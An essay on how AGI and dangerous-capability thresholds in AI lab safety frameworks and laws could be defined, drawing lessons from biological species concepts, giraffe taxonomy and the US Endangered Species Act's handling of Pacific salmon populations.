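# Defining AGI thresholds for use in policy and lab commitments

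## Capability thresholds and the difficulty of defining general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, of which AGI is the best known. Companies and governments have begun to write rules and commitments that depend on how capable an AI system is. A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which such a rule or commitment takes effect. Crossing it usually triggers a duty, such as guarding the model against theft, restricting who may use it, or halting its development.

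Many thresholds belong to an if-then commitment. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. In a hypothetical example, a company promises that if one of its models can break into a water plant's control system without human help, only customers whose identity the company has checked may use that model. Until a model can do this, the company has to do little beyond testing. People who expect such a model next year and people who never expect one can therefore accept the same commitment, because they need to agree only on what should happen if it arrives.

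It is hard to tell whether the "if" in an if-then commitment has been met. The Carnegie primer considers a model that could coach a novice in making a chemical or biological weapon. An ideal experiment would give two groups of novices the same equipment, give only one group the model, and see who succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on the questions is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not be close to it. Some developers therefore leave a buffer and apply the safeguards when tests suggest that the threshold is near. This means that a test result triggers the safeguards, rather than the ability named in the commitment.

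### Where thresholds appear

Most of the published thresholds are in safety frameworks, which are company policies that link capability thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic wrote the first in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. The most common abilities were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, and general intelligence was not among them. Even the coding company Magic, which called its framework an *AGI Readiness Policy*, tied its thresholds to cyberattacks, AI research, biological weapons, and a model's ability to copy itself and keep running.

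Laws and codes of practice set thresholds in several ways. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets them set those thresholds themselves. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers. The EU's AI Act uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the Act presumes a systemic risk above 10^25 of these operations (FLOP). Training compute is an easily measured proxy for that risk.

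A few thresholds do name general intelligence. The best-known is in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, and some legislators have used the term, or "superintelligence", in bills.

### Four problems that people confuse

People who call a threshold unclear may mean that the parties hold rival definitions, that the wording is ambiguous, that the wording is vague, or that nobody can measure the ability well enough. These problems have different remedies, so it matters which one applies.

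The most familiar problem with AGI is that people define it differently. The policy researcher Helen Toner lists some of the disagreements: whether AI must match people or exceed them, whether physical tasks count, and whether what matters is doing valuable work or learning as efficiently as a person does. Google DeepMind's researchers grade systems by how well they perform and on how many tasks. *A Definition of AGI*, a proposal with more than thirty authors, uses the mental abilities of a well-educated adult as its standard. The AI researcher François Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Aguilera Briones (2026) writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that these three measures are "three quantities" rather than three estimates of the same thing.

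In 2026, four academics at the University of California, San Diego and the University of Virginia argued in *Nature* that generally intelligent machines already exist by reasonable standards, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reported. Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* carried the reply that they had reached this conclusion by redefining the term. More test scores would not have resolved the disagreement. Aguilera Briones expects such disputes to continue, drawing on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's observation that some words both describe and praise a thing, so competent speakers keep disputing them whatever the evidence.

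Differing definitions explain some disagreements about AGI, but not all of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. The paper also reports that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often disagree widely even when they share a definition.

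Ambiguity is a narrower problem, in which a wording has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may be precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of "child", which can mean anyone's offspring or a young person. In AI policy, "human-level" could refer to an average adult, a trained professional or the best expert alive, with or without a computer. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from this that the phrase cannot serve as a theoretical definition. This is less of a problem for someone drafting a contract, who can specify which people, tasks and tools are meant. An author can resolve an ambiguity by stating the intended meaning, but this does not settle a dispute between rival definitions, because each side may understand the other's definition and still reject it.

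Vagueness remains even after the drafter has chosen a meaning. A vague term has no sharp boundary, so it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The standard illustration is the heap paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. Adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so two grains do not make a heap either, nor do three. Repeating this step leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap. By the same reasoning, removing grains one at a time from a heap of a million leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

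As of December 2025, Anthropic's safety framework included a threshold for a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. If giving a novice one useful hint is not significant help, giving one more would hardly change the verdict. A company could therefore release a slightly better model every few weeks without any single release obviously crossing the threshold.

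More testing may not settle whether a borderline system has general intelligence. The encyclopedia's entry on vagueness distinguishes borderline cases that a better method of inquiry would settle from those that no inquiry could settle, because the word's meaning leaves them open. A legislature can still define "child" as anyone under eighteen. That definition is a choice rather than a discovery about where childhood ends, and people can judge it by its simplicity, its usefulness and its fit with the clear cases. Philosophers dispute whether vague words have hidden sharp boundaries, but a boundary that nobody can find would not help someone who has to apply a threshold.

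A threshold can be hard to measure even when its wording is exact. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is based on a doubling of the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared this threshold met in November 2026. But METR estimated the recent speed-up at about twofold, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so the threshold falls in the middle of that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

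In practice people mix these problems up and often call them all "ambiguous". When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its framework, it wrote that capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish.

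Most of this is uncertainty about measurement, but the threshold itself is also somewhat vague. Even if a perfect trial showed how much the model helped, someone would still have to decide whether that much help was significant. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats this vagueness as a separate problem, which appears when developers can no longer model a question as technical uncertainty. Anthropic dealt with its own doubts by applying the safeguards without establishing that its models had crossed the threshold, a practice called precautionary activation below. This protected against the risk, but it did less to further Anthropic's hope that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. As the company admitted, its own uncertainty made its case weak.

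### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued about how precise laws should be, and they divide them into rules and standards. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, illustrates the difference with driving laws. A limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule because only the driver's speed matters. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, and a court applying it has to consider the weather, the traffic and anything else relevant. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a standard gets its content afterwards.

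Korobkin treats rules and standards as ends of a spectrum. A speed limit becomes more like a standard if judges often excuse violations. A duty to provide "habitable" apartments becomes more like a rule once a court has held that an apartment without heating is never habitable and later courts follow that decision. The EU's compute figure is close to a rule, while the phrase "significantly help" is close to a standard.

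Rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so they work better when the same dispute recurs often. Standards work better when disputes are rare, the facts vary widely, or technology keeps changing the right answer. This reasoning seems to favor standards for advanced AI, and Microsoft defended the qualitative thresholds in its own framework on similar grounds, citing their flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. An earlier numerical rule for computers gives some support to this view. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so fast that, according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective.

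Someone has to apply a standard, however. Courts do this for driving, but under a voluntary AI safety framework it is largely the company that wrote the framework and wants to release the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there is no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before the model is released. Korobkin lists self-serving bias among the habits of mind that may affect rules and standards differently, and a phrase like "meaningful uplift" leaves more room for such bias than a number does. The case for flexible wording in AI is therefore weaker than the speed of the technology would suggest, at least until outsiders have a say in how companies apply that wording.

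### Two questions, and why species law bears on them

Views differ on whether rules that take effect at some level of AI ability need a single definition of general intelligence. Aguilera Briones argues that nobody can adjudicate a regulatory trigger or a contractual right that depends on AGI until someone defines AGI. The opposing view, definitional pluralism, holds that a term can have several legitimate definitions, each for its own purpose. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* leans this way. It sets aside the search for a universally best definition and asks whether people want to build AI, study its effects or regulate it. The two positions are partly compatible, because a contract can define AGI for its own purposes without settling the definition for anyone else. They conflict when a law or a promise uses the term but leaves its meaning to be settled later.

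Some parties gain from leaving a threshold vague, and others gain from having it drawn in a particular place. Whoever applies the threshold still has to decide borderline cases.

Endangered-species law is a useful comparison for AGI thresholds because it imposes costly duties based on the term "species", which biologists define in competing ways. The term is also vague. The philosopher Baumgaertner lists "is a species" alongside "is bald" and "is a heap" as examples of vague predicates. Under the US Endangered Species Act of 1973, whether a group of fish counts as a species can affect how an agency runs a dam. Landowners, industries and conservation groups have therefore had strong reasons for half a century to press for the classification that suits them, and officials and judges have had to decide without waiting for biologists to agree. AI safety frameworks date back only to 2023, and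 few of the disputes about them have been settled.

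## Why biologists have many definitions of a species

A species concept is a rule for deciding which organisms form one species. Biologists have proposed more than twenty, so two biologists can agree on every fact about a group of animals and still count different numbers of species in it. Biologists disagree partly about what a species is and partly about where one species ends and the next begins. Which concept they use has practical effects, because conservation bodies, trade treaties and national laws rely on lists of species.

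### Four common species concepts

The ornithologist Ernst Mayr set out the biological species concept in 1942, and it is still the one most people learn at school. It defines a species as a group of populations whose members interbreed, or could if they met, and do not interbreed with other such groups. Only mating in nature counts, so lions and tigers are separate species even though they have produced cubs in zoos. The concept helps explain why species stay distinct, because a useful gene can spread through a population that interbreeds but rarely gets beyond it. However, it does not apply to organisms that never mate, and palaeontologists cannot test it on fossils. It is also hard to apply to populations that live far apart. If similar birds live on two distant islands, nobody can observe whether they would interbreed, so a taxonomist (a biologist who classifies organisms) has to guess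 from their songs, plumage and DNA.

In 1983 Joel Cracraft, also an ornithologist, proposed a phylogenetic species concept, which defines a species as the smallest group of organisms that share a line of descent and that a biologist can tell apart from every other such group. One consistent difference in feather colour or DNA can be enough, whether or not the groups interbreed. *New perspectives on the nature of species*, a defence of this concept, lists as an advantage that taxonomists can apply it to populations that live apart. However, it is hard to know when to stop dividing populations into separate species, because a taxonomist who sequences enough DNA can find a consistent difference between almost any two isolated populations. For example, fish in an isolated desert spring gradually acquire mutations that fish in the next spring lack.

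Leigh Van Valen's ecological species concept, from 1976, defines a species by how its members live. A species is a lineage (a line of ancestors and descendants) with its own adaptive zone, roughly the resources it uses and the predators and parasites it faces. Van Valen had oaks in mind, because different kinds of oak exchange genes but continue to grow in different conditions. The concept works less well for animals whose groups eat different foods without clearly being separate species. Off the Pacific coast of North America, some killer whales eat fish while others in the same waters hunt seals and porpoises, and biologists have long disputed whether they belong to the same species.

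The oldest definition is the morphological concept, under which taxonomists group organisms by physical form. They often have no alternative with fossils and old museum specimens. But appearance can mislead them, because members of one species can look different and members of separate species can look alike. Carl Linnaeus, the founder of modern classification, gave male and female mallards different species names because they look so different. European naturalists treated two common bats as a single species, the pipistrelle, until the 1990s, when researchers noticed that some called at about 45 kilohertz and others at about 55. The two kinds look almost identical but do not normally interbreed.

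### Asexual organisms, ring species and hybridising plants

Bdelloid rotifers are microscopic freshwater animals whose females reproduce without mating, and nobody has ever found a male. If a species is a group that interbreeds, then either bdelloids have no species or each individual is its own species. Neither answer helps biologists, since bdelloids fall into recognisable clusters that differ in form and diet. Taxonomists classify them by those differences, so in practice they use a different species concept for bdelloids than for birds.

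Ring species are a problem for Mayr's test even though their members mate. *Ensatina* salamanders live in the mountains around California's Central Valley, and neighbouring populations interbreed around most of the ring. Where the two ends meet in southern California, the salamanders look quite different and seldom interbreed. Mayr's test therefore gives one species if applied to neighbours and two if applied to the ends. This resembles the heap paradox, with populations in place of grains. Ring species are rarer and less tidy than textbooks suggest. Genetic work on the greenish warblers around the Tibetan Plateau, another famous example, found past gaps in the chain.

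Plants hybridise more readily than most animals, so a botanist who applied Mayr's test strictly to oaks would have to merge kinds that anyone can tell apart by their leaves. Plants can also become isolated within a generation or two, when a plant's chromosomes double and its offspring can no longer breed successfully with the plants around them. By Mayr's test these offspring can be a new species, but a botanist who goes by appearance may see no difference.

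*The Warps and Wefts of a Polyploidy Complex*, a study of ox-eye daisies and their relatives, gives two reasons why most species concepts do not work for all organisms: species form by a continuous process, and the traits that matter most differ across the tree of life. Better data would not remove either difficulty.

### Pluralism and its critics

Some philosophers have concluded that there is no single correct species concept. Philip Kitcher gave an influential defence of this view, a form of definitional pluralism, in 1984. He argued that biologists ask different kinds of questions, and that each kind calls for its own way of grouping organisms. One of his examples was an all-female lizard that arose when two other species crossed. Suppose all these lizards died and a second crossing later produced more of the same kind. A biologist tracing ancestry would have reason to count two species,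 because no line of descent connects the old lizards to the new ones, but a biologist studying how their bodies work would not. Kitcher thought both classifications could be correct.

John Dupré went further and included the interests of non-scientists. Botanists have placed onions and garlic in the lily family, but a cook has good reasons to keep them apart from lilies. Dupré called this position "promiscuous realism". It is a form of realism because the similarities that the cook and the botanist rely on all exist in the plants.

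Marc Ereshefsky's version, published in 1992, is more radical. Ereshefsky argued that interbreeding, common ancestry and ecological pressure each produce a real kind of lineage, and that these lineages often overlap only partly. For instance, some lineages that share an adaptive zone do not interbreed, and asexual lineages share common ancestry without interbreeding. If the different kinds of lineage have nothing important in common except the label "species", the label misleads people into thinking they do. Ereshefsky therefore proposed dropping the general category and speaking of "biospecies", "phylospecies" and "ecospecies".

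David Hull was the best-known critic of pluralism. His main worry was that pluralists had no principled way to exclude a bad concept. If every purpose justifies a classification, nobody has to give one up, and biologists lose a reason to test their concepts against each other. Hull thought science made more progress when people pushed one view as far as it would go. But in a 1997 essay, he also argued that no concept could be perfect, because biologists want one that covers all organisms, is easy to apply and matters to evolutionary theory, and improving it in one respect tends to make it worse in another. For example, Mayr's concept matters a great deal to theory but leaves out the rotifers.

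Pluralists can answer part of Hull's objection, because they accept only concepts that help explain something. Ereshefsky's terms would also prevent some misunderstandings between specialists, but they would not help much with a shared list. A customs officer or a wildlife agency needs to know whether two populations have one entry or two, and "two phylospecies but one biospecies" does not answer that question.

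### De Queiroz's proposal

Kevin de Queiroz, a biologist at the Smithsonian Institution, has argued since the late 1990s that the rival concepts agree more than they seem to. He defines a species as a separately evolving metapopulation lineage. A metapopulation lineage is a set of connected local populations followed through time. Its members don't have to look different from other species, occupy a different niche or be unable to interbreed with them. *Two Invaders Instead of One*, a study of invasive beetles, quotes his condition: "They only have to be evolving separately from other such lineages."

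The older concepts then become kinds of evidence. When one lineage splits into two, the halves may gradually come to look different, lose the ability to interbreed and adapt to different conditions, and each of these changes is a sign that they have separated. *A New Dolphin Species, the Burrunan Dolphin Tursiops australis sp. nov*, which describes a dolphin from southern Australia, calls these changes "thresholds crossed by diverging lineages". Mayr and Cracraft had each used one threshold as the definition of a species. *Phylogeography of the Anaspides richardsoni species clade (Anaspidacea, Anaspidesidae)*, a study of Tasmanian freshwater crustaceans, describes De Queiroz's proposal as the dominant concept at present.

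It does settle some arguments, such as whether the ability to interbreed or a fixed difference in DNA is what makes a species. Taxonomists who accept it can instead ask whether two populations are evolving separately, and collect several kinds of evidence. In the beetle study, this approach led the researchers not to split a species whose African and tropical American populations differ slightly in form. An ocean between two populations does not prove that they are evolving separately, so the researchers recommended molecular work to find out.

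However, more evidence will not always help. *A foundation monograph of Ipomoea (Convolvulaceae) in the New World*, on the plant group that includes morning glories and the sweet potato, notes that the changes that separate lineages need not all occur and do not come in a regular order. One pair of lineages may look different long before they stop interbreeding, while another may stop interbreeding long before they look different. According to the monograph, many species should be clear, but in other cases the degree of separation "comes down to taxonomic judgement". Two taxonomists may know exactly how many genes a pair of populations exchange and still disagree about whether that is few enough to call them separate species.

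Separation can also be temporary. Two kinds of stickleback lived side by side in Enos Lake, on Vancouver Island, and rarely interbred. In the 1990s they began to interbreed much more often and merged into one. A biologist who visited in 1980 would have had good evidence of two separately evolving lineages. De Queiroz's definition does not specify how long a separation has to last, so it does not settle whether these were two species that later fused or one species that had never fully divided.

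Asexual organisms also remain a problem. Mating connects the populations of a sexual species, but in asexual rotifers each mother and her daughters form a line that evolves separately. Something else must hold a rotifer species together, such as a shared way of life. Ereshefsky has used cases like this to argue that "lineage" covers several different things. If he is right, defining species as lineages still leaves biologists with more than one definition.

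De Queiroz's proposal therefore shifted much of the disagreement from what "species" means to which populations are evolving separately. Biologists who accept the proposal share a meaning for the word, but "evolving separately" is vague, and most of the old borderline cases remain borderline. The proposal is still an improvement, because many pairs of populations are not borderline and taxonomists can now agree on those for the same reasons. It helps least with recently separated populations, which are often the ones whose protection is in dispute.

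### How the choice changes the number of species

*The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies* (Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues, 2004) measured how much the choice of concept changes the number of species counted. It compared published counts for groups of organisms that taxonomists had classified under both a phylogenetic concept and another concept. The phylogenetic classifications contained 48% more species overall. Because they divided the same organisms among more species, each species had a smaller population and range on average.

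A small population or range can help qualify a species as threatened, so changing the species concept can lengthen the list of endangered species even if no animals have died. Agapow and colleagues also estimated that recovering every species then listed under the US Endangered Species Act would cost about $4.6 billion, and that widespread use of the phylogenetic concept could raise this to about $7.6 billion.

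Both figures may be too high to serve as forecasts. Taxonomists tend to re-examine a group when they suspect that it contains unrecognised species, so the groups in the survey may have contained more of them than most. The cost estimate is probably too high because much of the money spent on protecting a forest can benefit more than one species that lives there. But even half the estimated increase in cost would matter to an agency with a fixed budget.

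Biologists call this kind of growth "taxonomic inflation", meaning that a list gets longer because the concept changed, not because anyone discovered a new organism. The term suggests that the extra species are not quite real, but supporters of the phylogenetic concept would say that the older lists were too short. *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes* raises the more awkward possibility that taxonomists split species partly to get them protected. The counts alone cannot show whether this happens, because a taxonomist who wanted to save a population and one who preferred Cracraft's concept would produce the same list.

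### The dispute over who should decide

Any taxonomist can propose to split or merge species by publishing a paper, and each government or conservation body then decides whether to follow it. *Taxonomy anarchy hampers conservation*, a 2017 comment in *Nature* by Stephen Garnett and Les Christidis, argued that this freedom was doing harm. Garnett told Charles Darwin University, where he worked, that a sudden change in taxonomy could mean a population was no longer threatened, or could create more species to protect than conservation budgets could cover. Christidis, a taxonomist, thought the subject was too important "to allow vagueness in the definition of a species".

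They wanted the International Union of Biological Sciences, a federation of scientific bodies, to take charge. *Professors call for an end to the chaotic classification of organisms* (2017) describes their four-step plan. The union would first agree to the role, then create a commission to set rules for taxonomy, then add subcommittees for particular groups of organisms, and finally set up a judicial committee to settle disputes.

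Many taxonomists were angry. *Taxonomy is not beholden to its dependencies* (2017) rejected the idea that taxonomy was a service in need of governance, and described it as an independent science on which others depend. The largest reply was *Taxonomy based on science is necessary for global conservation* (2018), by Thomson, Pyle and colleagues, with well over a hundred signatories from museums, universities and botanic gardens. They argued that a species is a scientific hypothesis about which organisms belong together. Scientists test hypotheses through peer review and accept or reject them as a community, they wrote, and no other science would let an outside body decide which ones were allowed. Garnett and Christidis had written that international conservation agreements assume that species are fixed. Thomson and colleagues thought that this assumption was the real mistake, because species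 boundaries change as knowledge improves, and that lawmakers should adapt to those changes.

They also accused the pair of confusing taxonomy with nomenclature, the system of rules for naming organisms. International codes determine, for example, which name is valid when two people have named the same beetle. The codes do not determine whether a group of beetles is one species or two, which Thomson and colleagues consider a question for research.

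Garnett and Christidis (2018), in *Science-based taxonomy still needs better governance*, denied the confusion and narrowed their proposal. They wanted new classifications to be tested after publication, before conservation bodies accepted them, and did not want to stop anyone from publishing. They also did not believe that the law would adapt to changing science, and argued that lawyers would choose a definition for taxonomists if taxonomists did not organise themselves. A property-rights group, the Pacific Legal Foundation, had already petitioned the US government to adopt Mayr's concept as the standard for the Endangered Species Act.

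Mammal and bird taxonomists had adopted different standards for what counts as a species, and Garnett and Christidis also conceded that this problem might be "insoluble", at least in the short term. They thought an approved list was a more practical goal. The existing lists were poor. The international convention on trade in endangered species, CITES, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) used different references for the same animals, and one of the CITES references for birds dated from 1975. A body of taxonomists could set criteria for a sound list and certify the lists that met them, without deciding what a species is.

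This proposal was better than the original because it met the strongest objection. A taxonomist who disagreed with an approved list could still publish and try to change it. Later work has mostly taken the same approach. *Principles for creating a single authoritative list of the world's species* begins by requiring that decisions about the list be independent of political and economic considerations. It also excludes conservation considerations, on the grounds that a list designed to suit conservationists might have no authority with anyone else, and it gives funders no say in the taxonomy.

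*Widespread support for a global species list with a formal governance system* then reported a worldwide survey of taxonomists, other scientists and people who use species lists. Respondents agreed surprisingly strongly that the world needs a single list, and had consistent views on how to run it. People who care about lists were probably more likely to answer, and it is easier to support a list in principle than to accept one that rejects a species you described. Compliance would be voluntary, so the list would depend on taxonomists and governments continuing to trust it.

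Ornithologists have come furthest towards agreeing on a list of species. In 2018 the compilers of four competing world checklists of birds were discussing how to harmonise them, and in June 2025 a joint working group published AviList, a single list of about 11,000 species. The group resolved the differences between the older lists case by case. Ornithologists still hold different species concepts, but they can use the shared list in the meantime.

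### The giraffe decision of 2025

For most of the past century, zoologists treated giraffes as one species with several subspecies, or recognisable regional forms. *Extensive population genetic structure in the giraffe* challenged this with DNA evidence of almost no interbreeding between neighbouring forms in the wild, and estimated that the groups had been separate for 130,000 to 1.6 million years. Later studies disagreed about how many species there are, and *Hierarchical Heuristic Species Delimitation Under the Multispecies Coalescent Model with Migration* notes that earlier work had produced every number from one to six.

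Much of the disagreement came from the methods. Petzold and Hassanin (2020), in *A comparative approach for species delimitation based on multiple methods*, found between two and six giraffe species in the same DNA, depending on which statistical technique they used. They warned that one popular family of methods, which reconstructs how populations split from a common ancestor, can identify too many species. They preferred to recognize three.

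Mayr's test did not give a simple answer either. Different kinds of giraffe interbreed in captivity, and people have reported occasional hybrids in the wild. *Genomic analysis reveals limited hybridization among three giraffe species in Kenya* analysed the genomes of 128 wild giraffes from Kenya, where the ranges of three kinds meet. It found some Nubian ancestry in 13 reticulated giraffes, probably from interbreeding long ago, but no statistically significant sign that the three kinds were still exchanging genes. The study concluded that the lineages were effectively isolated, which involves a judgement about how much mixing to ignore.

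IUCN still recognised only one giraffe species during these years. In an earlier assessment, it called this an "interim consensus" and said that changing it before a full review would be premature. Its giraffe specialists set up a task force for that review in 2024. IUCN's *An evaluation of the taxonomic status of giraffe (Giraffa spp.)*, published in August 2025, recognised four species: the northern, reticulated, Masai and southern giraffes. The task force used a scoring method called the Traffic Light System, which combines evidence from physical traits, genetics and geography rather than relying on a single species concept. This approach is close to what de Queiroz's proposal would suggest.

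Petzold and Hassanin counted three species where IUCN counts four because they grouped the reticulated giraffe with the northern giraffe. The Kenyan study also found the clearest traces of past interbreeding between these two. The evidence made a single species hard to defend but was less decisive between three and four, and according to IFAW's *How new science is changing giraffe conservation*, some taxonomists still dispute the number.

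The decision matters because IUCN also publishes the Red List, which grades species by their risk of extinction. IUCN last assessed the giraffe as a whole in 2016 and rated it vulnerable. Southern giraffes are numerous and increasing, which made the combined total look healthier than the other populations were. The New York Times (2025) reported preliminary data suggesting that three of the four new species are threatened.

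A table in the Giraffe Conservation Foundation's *Report on the Implementation of the Concerted Action for the Giraffe* (2025) shows that IUCN had already graded eight of the nine old giraffe subspecies separately on its Red List before the new classification. The Kordofan and Nubian giraffes were critically endangered, while the Angolan giraffe was of least concern. Under the new classification, the poorer grades will belong to whole species, which tend to get more attention from governments and donors than subspecies do. The task force also merged Rothschild's giraffe, which was only near threatened, into the critically endangered Nubian giraffe, so the Nubian giraffe will need a new assessment that counts both.

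The specialists planned to assess each of the four species for the Red List in 2026. Meanwhile, the foundation asked the parties to the Convention on Migratory Species, a wildlife treaty, to amend or close their giraffe programme, which they had written for a single species.

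## How the US Endangered Species Act defines a species, and what happened with Pacific salmon

Section 3(16) of the US Endangered Species Act defines "species" to include subspecies of animals and plants, and any "distinct population segment" of a vertebrate species, provided that its members interbreed when mature. The government can therefore protect a single vertebrate population as well as a full species or subspecies. The Act does not explain what a species itself is or adopt any of the species concepts that biologists argue over, so biologists have to supply the ordinary meaning. The National Academies' *Species Definitions and the Endangered Species Act* therefore treats the legal sense of the word as separate from its biological and everyday senses.

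The original 1973 wording was broader. It covered "any other group of fish or wildlife of the same species" that lived in the same area and interbred, which could include a population of butterflies or snails. In June 1978 the Supreme Court stopped work on the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to save a small fish, the snail darter. According to notes to the U.S. Code, Congress amended the Act later that year, replacing the phrase about groups with "distinct population segment" and limiting it to vertebrates. In 2025 biologists reported that the snail darter was only a population of a more widespread fish, the stargazing darter. Knowing this in 1978 would not necessarily have let work on the dam continue, because the Act's definition covers more than full species, as Unikowsky points out in *Trust the ichthyologists*.

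In 1979 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, warned that even the narrower wording could let an agency list the squirrels in a city park, and recommended abolishing the power to list populations. Congress kept the power, but a Senate committee wrote that it expected agencies to use it "sparingly". By 1996, only about 30 of the more than 300 native vertebrates on the list were listed as separate populations.

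Section 4 of the Act governs listing, the decision to classify a species as endangered or threatened. The government must make this decision "solely on the basis of the best scientific and commercial data available". "Commercial data" means information about trade in the species, and "solely" means the government cannot refuse to list a fish because protecting it would be expensive. The government can act on the best available evidence even if that evidence leaves some uncertainty.

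However, data could not establish what "distinct" means. The two agencies that apply the Act, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), had to decide how different a population must be to count as distinct. NMFS, which handles most marine species and salmon, had to decide first, for salmon.

### Why interbreeding did not identify the runs to protect

Pacific salmon hatch in fresh water, grow up at sea and usually return to their home stream to breed. Dams, logging and fishing had destroyed many of these runs by 1990, when NMFS received petitions to list five of them. *Pacific Salmon at the Crossroads* (Nehlsen, Williams and Lichatowich, 1991) counted 214 native runs in trouble in four western states, 101 of them at high risk of extinction. Only one of the 214 had protection under the Act. Nobody thought that a whole species, such as coho or chinook, was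 about to die out, so NMFS had to decide which runs were distinct.

Salmon usually return to their home streams to breed, but some stray and breed elsewhere, so Mayr's test of whether animals interbreed may not give a clear yes or no. Waples (1991), in *Pacific Salmon, Oncorhynchus spp., and the Definition of "Species"*, the paper on which NMFS based its policy, describes reproductive isolation in salmon as a matter of degree.

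A simple model by the geneticist Sewall Wright shows why. If M fish per generation move between populations and breed successfully, the share of genetic variation that lies between populations, rather than within them, settles at roughly 1/(4M + 1). One fish per generation gives 20%, five give about 5% and ten give about 2%. The share falls smoothly, so the model has no point at which two runs become one. Waples adds that natural selection can preserve important local differences even when strays keep the rest of the genes similar.

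Salmon are also hard to divide by stream. Those in a creek breed mostly with each other, but so do those in the larger tributary it joins and those in the whole river system, so each of these groups is partly isolated from its neighbours. Biologists also name runs by the season when the fish enter fresh water. Sometimes they simply pick a date and call fish that arrive before it "springs" and later ones "summers".

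Pink salmon in the same river can be almost completely isolated from each other. They live for two years, so fish that spawn in even years practically never meet fish that spawn in odd years. This isolation was a major reason NMFS treated the two groups as separate units and assessed each one's risk of extinction. Most salmon runs are less isolated than this but don't mix freely.

### The evolutionarily significant unit

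Waples proposed that a population should count as distinct if it was an "evolutionarily significant unit" (ESU) of its species. To qualify, it had to breed in substantial isolation from other populations of the species and be an important part of the species' "evolutionary legacy", meaning the inherited variety on which its future evolution depends.

For the first test, biologists could tag fish to see how many strayed, compare genes, or look for waterfalls and other barriers. They could also ask how soon fish from elsewhere would repopulate the stream if the whole run disappeared. A stream that would refill within a few years probably did not hold an isolated run. Each method has weaknesses. For example, a tagged salmon may enter the wrong stream and leave without breeding, and an apparent barrier may not stop fish.

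The second test is whether losing the run would significantly reduce the variety of the species. Waples listed three relevant questions: whether the run is genetically distinct, whether it lives in unusual habitat, and whether it has unusual adaptations. The city squirrels fail this test because, although they may be cut off from other squirrels, losing them would probably reduce the species' variety very little. Fish isolated by a recently built dam usually fail it for the same reason.

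The two tests also dealt with an ambiguity in the word "distinct", which can mean separate, like two houses, or different, like two styles of house. Waples required both, which was a sensible reading of the statute but not the only possible one. Some commenters argued to NMFS that separation alone should be enough, or that any geographically separate population should qualify.

NMFS adopted the proposal in November 1991 in its *Policy on Applying the Definition of Species Under the Endangered Species Act*. Fourteen of the 21 commenters agreed with its general framework, but several wanted firmer definitions of phrases such as "important component" and "substantially reproductively isolated". NMFS replaced "unique" with "unusual" or "distinctive" after a commenter observed that every habitat is unique if you look closely enough. It declined to set numerical limits, because populations differ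 by degrees and do not always have clear boundaries. Daniel Rohlf criticized the policy in *There's something fishy going on here*, complaining that more than twenty years after the Act, the agencies still lacked a clear sense of which "species" to protect.

Coho from the lower Columbia River show how much the policy left to NMFS's judgment. In 1991 the agency refused to list them because it could not identify a distinct surviving natural run. In June 2005 it listed them as threatened. The tests had not changed, but the agency had more evidence and judged it differently.

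### The 1996 policy and the salmon of Maine

For other vertebrates, the two agencies adopted a joint policy in 1996, while NMFS kept its own for Pacific salmon. The Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service's *Policy Regarding the Recognition of Distinct Vertebrate Population Segments* (1996) has three steps:

1. **Discreteness.** The population must be "markedly separated" from others of its kind by physical, bodily, ecological or behavioural factors. Alternatively, an international border can divide it from them if the countries on each side manage or protect the animals in significantly different ways.
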